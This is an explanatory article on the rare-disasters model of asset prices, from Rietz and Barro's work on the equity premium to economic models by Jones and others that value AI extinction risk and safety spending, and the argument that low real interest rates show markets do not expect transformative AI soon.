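# The Rietz–Barro rare disasters model and what asset prices imply about AI catastrophe

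## Rare disasters and the returns on stocks and bonds, 1985–2006

The rare disasters model is a theory that investors demand high returns on stocks, and accept low returns on safe government debt, because they fear infrequent collapses in consumption, such as the Great Depression or the ruin of an economy in war. Rietz (1988) proposed it in *The Equity Risk Premium* to solve a puzzle that two other economists had posed in 1985. Few economists adopted the idea until *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006) compared it with a century of data from 35 countries. Economists have since used this and related models to study how much a society should pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and whether market prices can be used to infer what investors expect from advanced AI. Much of that later work depends on a result in a working paper, *Rare Events and the Equity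 Premium* (Barro 2005), that fear of a disaster people survive lowers the interest rate, while fear of extinction raises it.

### Why an asset that pays in bad times costs more

An extra unit of consumption matters more to someone who has little than to someone who has plenty. Economists call the value of that extra unit marginal utility and usually assume that it equals C^(−γ), where C is consumption and γ is risk aversion. With γ = 3, a person whose consumption has just halved values an extra unit 2³ = 8 times as highly as before. Someone with γ = 10 would refuse a coin toss that cuts consumption by 8% on tails, whatever the prize for heads. With γ = 3, the cut would have to be about 30% for the person to refuse any prize.

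Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone's consumption halves next year. A contract that pays $100 in that event, and nothing otherwise, pays $1 on average. Leaving aside growth and impatience, a person with γ = 3 would pay about $8 for it, because the money arrives when it is worth most to them. Shares, by contrast, pay less when the economy shrinks, so people will hold them only at a price low enough to give a high average return.

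The pricing condition puts this in symbols:

1 = E[ e^(−ρ) × (C₁/C₀)^(−γ) × R ]

Here C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, and R is the asset's gross return after inflation (1.05 for a gain of 5%). Time preference, ρ, is the rate at which people discount future well-being merely because it is later, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen. The condition means that the well-being a person gives up by buying a little more of an asset today equals the well-being they can expect from the payoff, and it holds for every asset. A risk-free asset has the same R whatever happens, so the risk-free rate depends only on ρ and on what people expect of their own consumption. The rate is high when people expect to be richer, because they want to borrow, and low when they fear becoming poorer, because they want to save.

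γ measures dislike of risk, and 1/γ is also the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, people's willingness to shift consumption between dates when the interest rate changes. Using one parameter for both causes problems later.

### The equity premium puzzle

In *The Equity Premium*, Mehra and Prescott (1985) asked whether this condition could account for American returns between 1889 and 1978. Over that period, stocks returned 6.98% a year after inflation and short-term safe debt returned 0.80%. The difference, called the equity premium, was 6.18 percentage points.

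Mehra and Prescott's model economy had one representative household, which owned a single productive asset and consumed its output. To match the historical record, they had consumption either grow by 5.4% or shrink by 1.8% each year. They then tried values of risk aversion (γ) from zero to ten, along with different rates of time preference, and kept the combinations that gave an average safe return between 0 and 4%. The largest equity premium among these was 0.35%.

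Ordinary fluctuations contribute roughly γσ² to the premium, where γ is risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. With σ at 3.6%, even γ = 10 yields only about 1.3 points. A γ that high also makes the model's safe rate too high, because people who expect to grow richer by 1.8% a year, and who value extra consumption much less when rich, will lend only at a rate above 11%. Mehra and Prescott generously allowed γ to be as high as ten, though most of the studies they cited put it at two or below. They concluded that the explanation probably lay in some friction that models of this class leave out.

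### Rietz's crash state

Rietz thought that conclusion too drastic. He kept the model and added a third state, a crash that happens with a small probability and never two years in a row. Growth returns to normal the year after a crash, but no rebound makes up the loss. In his main example, consumption needs 38 years of average growth to regain its old level.

In one calibration of that example, output has a 0.08% chance of halving each year, which is once in 1,250 years on average. With γ = 7 and almost no time preference, the model yields a safe rate of 0.82% and a premium of 6.18%, very close to the American figures. Such an unlikely event has such a large effect because, at γ = 7, an extra unit of consumption is worth 128 times as much after output halves. Multiplying 128 by the 0.08% probability shows that the risk lowers the safe rate by about ten percentage points.

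Rietz also tried crashes of other sizes. If output falls by only a quarter, the probability has to be around 1% a year and γ close to nine. If nearly all output vanishes, which he called unprecedented but conceivable, a probability of 0.01% a year is enough, with γ at about 1.6. A modeller can therefore trade the size of a disaster against its probability and γ, and the model can't determine which combination is right without evidence on actual disasters.

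Mehra and Prescott replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Monetary Economics* with a four-page paper, *The equity risk premium: A solution?* (1988). They wanted historical evidence that such crashes occur. They also noted that if fear of disaster holds down the interest rate, the rate should fall when fear rises. People probably worried about another depression just after the Second World War and less as the years passed, yet real interest rates did not rise significantly. The risk of nuclear war must have been low before 1945, and higher before the Cuban missile crisis than after it, but real rates did not follow that pattern either.

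For the next fifteen years, economists generally sided with Mehra and Prescott over Rietz. By Barro's count, their 1985 article had 597 citations by the end of 2004, and Rietz's had 49.

### A century of disasters

Barro responded most directly to the reply's demand for evidence. Using Angus Maddison's historical national accounts, he looked for every fall of 15% or more in output per head during the twentieth century in 20 rich countries and 15 in Latin America and Asia. He counted each episode, from start to finish, as one disaster, even if it was a wartime slump that lasted six years. He left out five slumps after wars, such as the American demobilisation of 1944–1947, because consumer spending had mostly not fallen.

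That left 60 disasters in 35 countries over 100 years, which gives a probability p of 1.7% a year. The mean fall was 29%. The largest falls, in Germany and Greece during and after the Second World War, reached 64%, and the fall in the American depression of 1929–1933 was 31%. Among the rich countries, only Switzerland and Britain had no disasters, and Britain only when war aftermaths are excluded.

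For his baseline, Barro set γ at 4 and time preference at 3% a year, and drew disaster sizes from the historical record. In his data, government bills returned 7.5% a year during the Depression while stocks lost 15.3%, but in the two world wars inflation destroyed much of the bills' value and they did about as badly as stocks. He therefore assumed that when a disaster strikes, there is a 40% chance that bills lose value by the same percentage that output falls.

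Adding disasters to this economy lowers the expected bill rate from 12.7% to 3.5% and raises the equity premium from 0.16% to 3.6%. Companies also borrow, which concentrates risk on their shareholders, and debt equal to half the value of equity raises the premium to 5.4%. The historical average premium for the G7 countries was about 7%, with a bill return close to zero. Disasters therefore bring both figures most of the way to their historical averages, in a model that uses a γ many economists would accept and disasters that actually happened.

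The count of 60 observations is less solid than it looks, because 47 of them belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression. Barro noted that one could instead count three global shocks in a century, a rate of 3% a year, but that rate would rest on a very small sample.

### Survivable disaster and extinction

Besides disasters that only cut consumption, Barro's 2005 working paper includes the end of the world, with all-out nuclear war and an asteroid collision as the prototypical examples. Barro dropped this possibility from the published article.

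Let g be trend growth and σ its ordinary volatility. Each year there is a probability p that consumption falls by a fraction b, and a probability δ, the extinction hazard, that everyone dies. Now apply the pricing condition to an asset that pays a fixed amount wherever anyone is alive to collect it. Ordinary growth and its fluctuations contribute γg − ½γ²σ² to the rate. The survivable disaster multiplies the expected marginal utility of the payoff by 1 + p[E(1−b)^(−γ) − 1], which makes the asset dearer and its return lower. Extinction removes a share δ of the states in which the payoff is of any use, which makes the asset cheaper and its return higher. Taking logarithms over a short period gives

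risk-free rate = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + δ − p[E(1−b)^(−γ) − 1]

The same steps for shares, less the line above, give

equity premium = γσ² + p × E{ b × [(1−b)^(−γ) − 1] }

In *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, Barro and Ursua (2011) interpret the last term as the product of the probability of a disaster, the fraction that shareholders lose in one, and the extra value of consumption at that time. The extinction hazard δ does not appear in the premium because shares and bills are equally worthless if nobody is left.

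With γ = 3, a 1% yearly chance of losing half of consumption makes the bracket in the formula 2³ − 1 = 7, which lowers the risk-free rate by 7 points and adds 3.5 points to the premium. Barro used one-year periods and got slightly smaller effects: the rate falls 6.7 points, from 9.3% to 2.6%, and the premium rises from 0.1% to 3.4%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction instead raises the rate by one point and leaves the premium unchanged, because it affects savers exactly as an extra point of impatience would. Lenders receive that higher rate in years when the world has not ended, which are the only years when anyone measures returns.

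Whether anyone survives a catastrophe affects the interest rate more than almost anything else about it. A survivable disaster lowers the rate, and this effect grows without limit as b, the fraction of consumption lost, approaches one. At γ = 3, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 90% of consumption lowers the rate by about ten percentage points. The same chance of everyone dying raises it by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points.

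On nuclear war, Barro replied that Mehra and Prescott had confused the two kinds of disaster. A war that halves consumption lowers the rate, but one that ends the world raises it, because people who may not live to spend their savings save less. This argument is consistent with earlier work by Joel Slemrod and Bruce Russett on saving and the fear of nuclear war. People who feared a nuclear exchange in 1962 presumably feared both kinds of disaster, so the net effect on the rate could have been positive or negative. With γ = 3 and disasters that halve consumption, the rate falls unless δ rises by more than seven times as much as p.

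In the 2006 article, Barro again concluded that a greater risk of nuclear war has an ambiguous effect on the bill rate, but for a different reason. The equations no longer include the end of the world, and the ambiguity comes instead from possible default on bills. A greater risk of war lowers the bill rate by making disaster more likely, but raises it by making bills more likely to go unpaid in the aftermath.

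This defence succeeds, but if a rise in the risk of nuclear war can move interest rates either way, Cold War rates can neither confirm nor refute the model unless someone measures the two probabilities separately. Barro considered using the Doomsday Clock, which shows the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' view of the danger, but decided against it because he thought its settings were ideological.

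Barro looked at real interest rates during America's wars. The expected real rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, was about −6.6% in 1864, −5.7% in 1918 and −6.8% in 1942. Most macroeconomic models imply high rates when a government spends heavily for a short time, so these low rates had been a mystery. Barro attributed them to a greater fear of future disaster. Vietnam does not fit this pattern, and the Depression does not appear to either, since his measure of the expected real rate reached 6.8% in 1932. His explanation is that the measure assumes people foresaw the deflation, which they probably did not. That is plausible, but it leaves no usable estimate of the expected real rate for the clearest economic disaster in the American record.

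### Weak points

Small changes in γ or in the size of disasters change the results a great deal. These are the 2005 paper's calibrations, before any allowance for corporate debt:

| Disaster | γ | Risk-free rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| 1% a year, lose half | 3 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 1% a year, lose half | 2 | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 1% a year, lose half | 4 | −2.3% | 6.9% |
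| 1% a year, lose a quarter | 3 | 8.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% a year, lose 60% | 3 | −4.3% | 8.1% |

At γ = 3, a loss of a quarter of GDP, the size of the Great Depression in many countries, adds almost nothing to the equity premium. Most of the premium comes from the wartime collapses. In the 2006 article, Barro calculated the γ needed to produce a 7% premium, with corporate debt included, at the historical frequency of disasters. It is 4.3 with the actual spread of disaster sizes, but would be 10 if every disaster were a loss of a quarter. Lowering γ from 4 to 3 cuts his baseline premium from 5.4% to 2.4%.

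A more damaging problem is that Barro treated each fall as instant and permanent. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2010), Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, including Barro himself, dropped both assumptions and estimated the course of disasters from annual consumption data for 24 countries. The typical disaster takes about six years to reach bottom, with consumption down by about 30%, and consumption then recovers roughly half of the loss.

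Recovery makes shares less risky because dividends come back, so share prices fall less in a disaster. Slow onset also weakens the mechanism, because share prices crash when the bad news arrives but consumption reaches its low point years later. Shareholders therefore take their losses before an extra unit of consumption is at its most valuable. Nakamura and colleagues needed γ = 6.4 to match the observed premium. Barro and Ursua report that the figure would be 4.4 if the losses were permanent and 3.0 if they were also instantaneous. They judged a γ of six implausibly high and thought the model needed another source of risk.

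The effect on safe rates has the same direction after this revision, but it is smaller at any given γ. In the estimated model, people still save heavily during a disaster, and short-term real rates are low. The extinction term doesn't change, because δ enters the risk-free rate one for one whatever the values of γ and b, and there is no recovery from extinction.

If the probability of disaster, p, is constant, the model's price–earnings ratio never changes and stock returns vary only as much as output does. That is about 5% a year in Barro's baseline, compared with an actual 23% in the G7 countries. Barro suggested letting p vary. A standard deviation in p of about a third of a percentage point a year would produce the observed swings in the price–earnings ratio and about the observed variation in the bill rate.

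In Barro's model, raising the probability of disaster, p, from 1.7% to 2.5% a year lifts the price–earnings ratio from 19.6 to 37.0. The greater risk makes people want to save more, including in shares, and when γ is above one this outweighs their wish to avoid risk. Yet share prices fell relative to earnings early in both world wars and the Korean War. To explain this, Barro supposed in 2005 that δ, interpreted mainly as the risk of a general loss of property, had also risen, by between three and seven times as much as p. Within that range, interest rates and share prices both fall.

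Later authors instead changed the assumed preferences, using a formula due to Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin that separates γ from the intertemporal elasticity of substitution. If that elasticity is above one, a greater fear of disaster lowers share prices, as one would expect. Xavier Gabaix, François Gourio and Jessica Wachter each built models in which the risk of disaster changes over time, and Barro and Ursua credit this approach with explaining volatile share prices and several other puzzles. Whether the elasticity exceeds one is disputed. Some estimates put it near zero, though Nakamura and colleagues argue that the crashes that usually accompany the start of a disaster are evidence for a high value.

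A changing p also has to be estimated from something other than the prices it is meant to explain. Estimating a single average took thousands of country-years of historical data, which cannot show what investors feared in a particular month. Options that pay only if the stock market plunges are a natural alternative, but the two attempts that Barro and Ursua describe produced very different results. Tim Bollerslev and Viktor Todorov attributed 5.6 percentage points of the American equity premium to rare events. David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin, using options on the same index over an overlapping period, found frequent jumps of less than 1% and needed a γ of about nine.

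## Putting a price on catastrophe risk, 2007–2026

If investors demand high returns because they fear disasters, people should also be willing to pay to make disasters less likely. In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2007, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009), Barro concluded that people would give up as much as 20% of GDP every year to remove disaster risk, and about 1.5% to remove ordinary booms and recessions. His method works only for disasters that leave people alive. To value the prevention of extinction, the Stanford economist Charles Jones used the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut.

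### The cost of disasters that people survive

In 1987 Robert Lucas calculated how much consumption Americans would give up to eliminate ordinary economic fluctuations. He found it was very little, and a 2003 version of the calculation put it at about a twentieth of 1%. Barro objected that Lucas's model can't explain why stocks return so much more than bills. If a model leaves out whatever investors dislike about risk, its estimate of what people would give up to avoid risk is probably wrong too. He therefore adopted Andrew Atkeson and Christopher Phelan's principle that economists should compute the cost of uncertainty in a model that at least roughly reproduces how markets price it.

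The disaster model passes that test for the equity premium and the safe rate when γ is about 4. Barro adopted Epstein and Zin's formula, kept γ at 4 and set the intertemporal elasticity of substitution at 2, so that a higher risk of disaster would lower share prices rather than raise them. He took the figure of 2 from Jonathan Gruber's study of savers who faced different tax rates. He thought the much lower estimates from national data were biased towards zero, because they rest on the assumption that interest rates move only with expected growth, when they also move with fear of disaster.

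He then asked what permanent cut in GDP would leave people exactly as well off without disasters as they are with them. At an elasticity of 2, the answer is

share of GDP given up = 1 − (1 − ½pVD)²

D = [E(1−b)^(1−γ) − 1 − (γ−1)E(b)] / (γ−1)

As before, p is the probability of disaster and b is its size. V is the ratio of share prices to dividends, 20.7 in the baseline, and is used to convert a yearly risk of permanent loss into a share of all future output. D is the harm a typical disaster does beyond its effect on average growth, which Barro held fixed. With his historical disasters, p is 1.7% and D is 0.73, and people would give up 24.0% of GDP to eliminate disaster risk. They would give up 1.65% to eliminate ordinary fluctuations, far more than Lucas estimated, mainly because Lucas treated recessions as temporary dips below a trend, while every shock in Barro's model is permanent.

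The cost of disaster risk depends heavily on γ, falling to 16.1% of GDP at γ = 3.5, 11.8% at γ = 3 and 4.6% at γ = 1. Barro's principle limits how low γ can be set, because the model's equity premium also falls, from 5.9% at γ = 4 to 2.6% at γ = 3. He advised against taking the results seriously for γ below 3.5. The elasticity matters less, since lowering it from 4 to 1 reduces the cost only from 24.7% to 22.6%. If removing disasters also raises average growth, the cost rises to 32.5%.

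All these figures assume permanent losses, but Nakamura and colleagues found partial recoveries, so 24% is probably too high for γ = 4. The estimate for ordinary recessions may be too low. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor estimated that people would give up about 15% of consumption to avoid post-war business cycles, even with low risk aversion, because recessions bring frequent small disasters.

### Why the method fails at extinction

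Barro counted only lost consumption, though he noted that deaths and injuries would raise the cost. He listed nuclear war and asteroid collisions among the disasters people would pay to prevent. Neither the formula for D nor the utility function behind it works for a disaster with no survivors.

In the basic model, a year's well-being from consumption C is C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which at γ = 3 is −1/(2C²). If today's consumption is 1, well-being is −0.5 today, −50 after a loss of 90%, and −5,000 after a loss of 99%. As the fraction lost, b, approaches one, well-being falls without limit, and the term (1−b)^(−γ) in the pricing formulas likewise grows without limit. If an analyst treats extinction as a 100% loss of consumption, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worse than any certain loss that leaves people any consumption at all. Setting the well-being of the dead at zero also fails, because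 the formula gives a negative number at every level of consumption, which would make the dead better off than the living.

Asset pricing avoids this difficulty because prices depend on the marginal utility of people who are alive to be paid. Adding a constant to well-being in every year of life doesn't change marginal utility, so it doesn't change prices in the basic model. But the constant determines how bad it is to die, so an analyst has to estimate it from other evidence.

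Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, added such a constant, ū, and set the well-being of the dead at zero:

u(C) = ū + C^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, which means a typical person would give up $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times consumption per person, which Jones put at $40,000. He chose ū to match this ratio, so today's well-being is 6 whether γ is 2 (ū = 7) or 3 (ū = 6.5). When γ is above one, well-being cannot exceed ū, so even infinite consumption would raise it only from 6 to 7 at γ = 2, and to 6.5 at γ = 3.

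### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

Jones used this function to ask how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for the growth that AI might bring. In his first model, running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, since ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With γ = 1, the value of life rises so slowly with wealth that reaching that point takes 40 years. By then, consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, society stops after 4.5 years, at an accumulated risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, even with γ = 1, because a year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption.

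The second model has a single gamble. AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth permanently from 2% to 10%. Jones also considered a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, so that people live 200 years on average. These are the largest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity, deaths halved |
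|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% figure follows from the ceiling on well-being. Raising well-being from 6 to the ceiling of 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk if consumption otherwise stood still. But ordinary growth of 2% would deliver much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

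Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because the gain, like the loss, is in years of life. Jones discounted future well-being at 1% a year plus the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. Even with no gain in consumption, that justifies a risk of 25%.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones cut the discount rate before mortality from 1% to −0.45%, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 fell to 3.1% for a singularity that didn't lengthen lives, but rose above 90% for one that did. He had held the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths made the population grow faster forever. Even with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%. These results assume that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10%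 of people. Jones acknowledged that many people reject this assumption, and that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

The choice of γ can also be challenged. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pointed out in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* (2025) that under Jones's utility function, a 1% rise in income should raise the value of life by about (γ + 1/6)%. Studies he cites put the actual rise at between 0.5% and 1%, which implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8. At such values well-being has no ceiling, and any chance of survival would justify gambling on infinite consumption. Jones found that implication unappealing and noted that most macroeconomists work with γ above one. Barro needed a γ of three or four to explain the equity premium. The evidence from wages and safety thus conflicts with the evidence from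 asset prices, and the acceptable risk can be well over 35% under the first or 2% under the second.

Jones's first model also assumes no growth without AI. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, assumed 2% growth instead, which in one case cut the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15 and in another made it best not to use AI at all. Houlden also tried a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only when γ was low and either the future counted for a lot or the pause achieved the larger cut. Otherwise the harm from delaying growth outweighed the benefit of added safety. According to Stanford GSB (2024), Jones cautioned that none of his results were predictive or prescriptive.

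### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took the development of AI as given and asked what society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. The figure includes only people alive today and is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk.

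Jones compared this with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least as large, similar spending might be reasonable. He didn't claim that the response to Covid was optimal. The comparison is also loose because 0.3% is roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how much risk the precautions removed. Lashkari added that the deaths and costs of a pandemic are far more concrete than those of an AI catastrophe.

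What society should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, people face a one-time risk of extinction, r, at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and each year's worth of GDP removes a fraction ξ of whatever removable risk is left. If total spending equals X years of GDP,

remaining risk = r × [(1−φ) + φ(1−ξ)^X]

Jones set r at 1% and both fractions at one half, with γ = 2. Spending a full year's GDP would then cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He found that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The recommended spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if society gives weight to one future generation the size of today's population.

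Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations. He drew the initial risk from 0 to 2%, the removable fraction from 0 to 100%, the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP from 0 to 99%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. With no weight on future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of simulations and zero in 33%, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. When he extended the range of initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

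These results are much larger than a $10 million value of life can justify. At that value, removing the entire 1% risk over ten years is worth about 12% of GDP a year, yet in the baseline society spends 15.8% to remove a third of it. Spending a full year's GDP cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 to each person but costs $85,000. The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units. Jones measured income in ten-year periods and the value of life in years of consumption, so the model counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one.

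When both are measured in years, optimal spending is zero in the baseline and in most of the simulations. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year. Very large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed or the spending has better returns.

In slides from August 2025, Jones called a smaller budget of $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. That is about $300 per American. At $10 million per life, the spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, or one in 33,000. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of only about 0.001 points, but he calibrated that curve to spending on the scale of the whole economy. The first research projects could reduce the risk by much more, or not at all.

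### Disputed inputs

No data exist on how well such spending works, and Lashkari questioned the figure in Jones's rougher calculation, where 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%. Jones addressed this by simulating a wide range of effectiveness. The simulations show how the optimum varies, but the average still depends on assuming that every level of effectiveness between useless and nearly perfect is equally likely.

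The probability of extinction is a guess too. Jones described the yearly risks in *The A.I. Dilemma* as "completely made up". For the later paper he relied on a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and he chose 1% to be conservative. Lashkari gave reasons to distrust such answers, including the framing of the questions and people's tendency to misjudge small probabilities. He also quoted critics who consider the survey slanted towards existential risk. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones replied that nobody has to believe the chance of doom is 90%, because even 1% justifies economically large action. On the corrected arithmetic, 1% justifies such action only if spending reduces the risk more effectively than his baseline assumes.

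Not knowing the probability isn't in itself a reason to do less. Lashkari suggested modelling people who dislike not knowing the odds and plan for the worst probability they consider plausible, which would tend to raise spending. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also found that a social planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible, particularly if AI-driven growth is fast and time preference is low. But people will learn more about the danger over time, and modelling a one-off decision, as Jones did, leaves out the value of waiting. Jones had conceded in the earlier paper that delaying AI until it is safer may be the best policy.

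Lashkari also doubted that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. Jones's slides list slowing down and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research, among possible strategies. Lashkari also asked why private companies would get the balance wrong. In Gilson's article, Jones explains this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory expects the others to race regardless of what it does, and may think itself safer than they are, so it races too. He suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

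Some of the outcomes Lashkari raised, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of political power, would leave people alive. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure those losses. Barro's method could price the fall in consumption, but not the loss of freedom or meaningful work.

Jones took the risk of extinction from expert opinion and used no asset prices in his calculations. Barro had accepted only models that roughly match what investors pay to avoid risk. Jones didn't test his valuations this way, so they can't show whether investors share the experts' fears.

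## The argument from low interest rates, 2023 onward

Interest rates offer one way to check whether investors share the experts' fears. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon, meaning AI that would either greatly accelerate economic growth or threaten human survival. They posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk, and developed it into a working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish 2023), which they were still revising in June 2026.

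Chow and colleagues argued that investors who expect transformative AI should demand high interest rates on long-term loans, whether they expect it to bring abundance or extinction. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them by then. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct has no reason to save. In both cases people lend less and borrow more, so interest rates rise. But long-term rates were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

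The simplest version of the rule is

real interest rate = ρ + γg

where g is the growth of consumption and time preference, ρ, includes any risk of extinction. This is the earlier formula for the risk-free rate without its terms for uncertainty and survivable disasters, so an extinction hazard of 1% a year still adds one point. A rise in growth from 2% to 10% adds 8 points if γ is 1 and 16 points if γ is 2. Chow and colleagues assumed that AI under human control would raise growth to 30% a year. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, that would lift the rate from 3% to 31%.

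Real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never exceeded 5%. At the end of 2022, 30-year inflation-indexed US government bonds yielded 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues preferred interest rates to share prices as a gauge because extinction and rapid growth can push share prices in opposite directions. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth would raise both future dividends and the rate at which investors discount them.

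### How timing and probability dilute the effect

A 30-year yield is an average over 30 years, so AI's effect on it depends on when AI arrives. If an extinction hazard of 1% a year begins after 20 years, it adds a third of a percentage point to the yield. If growth is certain to jump from 2% to 10% after 20 years, the yield rises by 2.7 points at γ = 1 and 5.3 points at γ = 2.

Uncertainty about whether AI arrives at all reduces the effect further. If the same jump in growth has only a 50% chance of happening, it adds just 1.1 points at γ = 1 and 1.7 at γ = 2. The bond keeps its usual value if the jump doesn't happen, so its price can fall by at most half, which would add about 2.3 points to the yield on a 30-year bond. The same limit applies to any outcome with a 50% chance, unless it also changes what people expect in the other half of cases.

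In their forum post, Chow and colleagues ran this calculation with forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computing power would suffice for transformative AI. They smoothed her figures into a yearly chance of 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052, and assumed a 15% probability that the AI would kill everyone. With γ at 1, the 30-year rate rises from 2.8% without AI to 5.9% with it. They then varied the dates:

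| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

In this model, the predicted interest rate depends little on whether transformative AI causes extinction. Raising the probability of extinction, given transformative AI, from zero to 100% lifts the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The difference is small because a couple of decades of 30% growth would make people so rich that a bond payment would be worth almost nothing to them, which is close to its value if they were dead.

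Without AI, the model gave a rate of 2.8%, which was 1.2 points above the actual yield of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attributed the gap to things the model leaves out, such as saving against bad times, and argued that the difference between scenarios was more informative than the level. But a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add only 1.1 points to the model's rate, less than the gap, so the actual yield doesn't rule out that investors believed in such a chance. The evidence against a 50% chance within five or ten years is much stronger, and Chow and colleagues were also most confident about that case.

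### Do real rates follow growth?

The argument holds only if interest rates respond to expected growth in practice. Economists have had trouble testing this because most bonds pay fixed sums of money, so calculating their real interest rates requires guessing how much inflation investors expected. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. By this relationship, the American 10-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. The data begin in 1985 at the earliest and the growth periods overlap, so they provide few independent tests.

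For the 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues compared 10-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next decade. For countries without inflation-linked bonds, they estimated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary yields, drawing on forecasts for 89 countries over about 30 years. They used the price of insurance against government default to remove default risk. Each additional percentage point of forecast growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher in the inflation-linked sample, which has about 400 observations, and 0.2 points higher in the larger sample. When they compared changes in forecasts with changes in rates, the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53, but changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

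In the simplest model, this estimate is γ. At γ = 0.53, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would add about 4 percentage points to the interest rate, half the effect at γ = 1. Errors in measuring expected growth may make the estimate too low, but it is far below the 3 or 4 that Barro needed to match the equity premium. These data also include no sustained growth anywhere near 30%.

Chow and colleagues had planned to include a causal test using patent announcements in the 2023 paper, but had not finished it. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that the June 2026 version finds medium-term real rates positively correlated with both forecast and actual growth across countries. Several earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship. Chow and colleagues think short-term rates are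 misleading because central banks raise them to slow the economy, so high rates can cause low growth for a few years.

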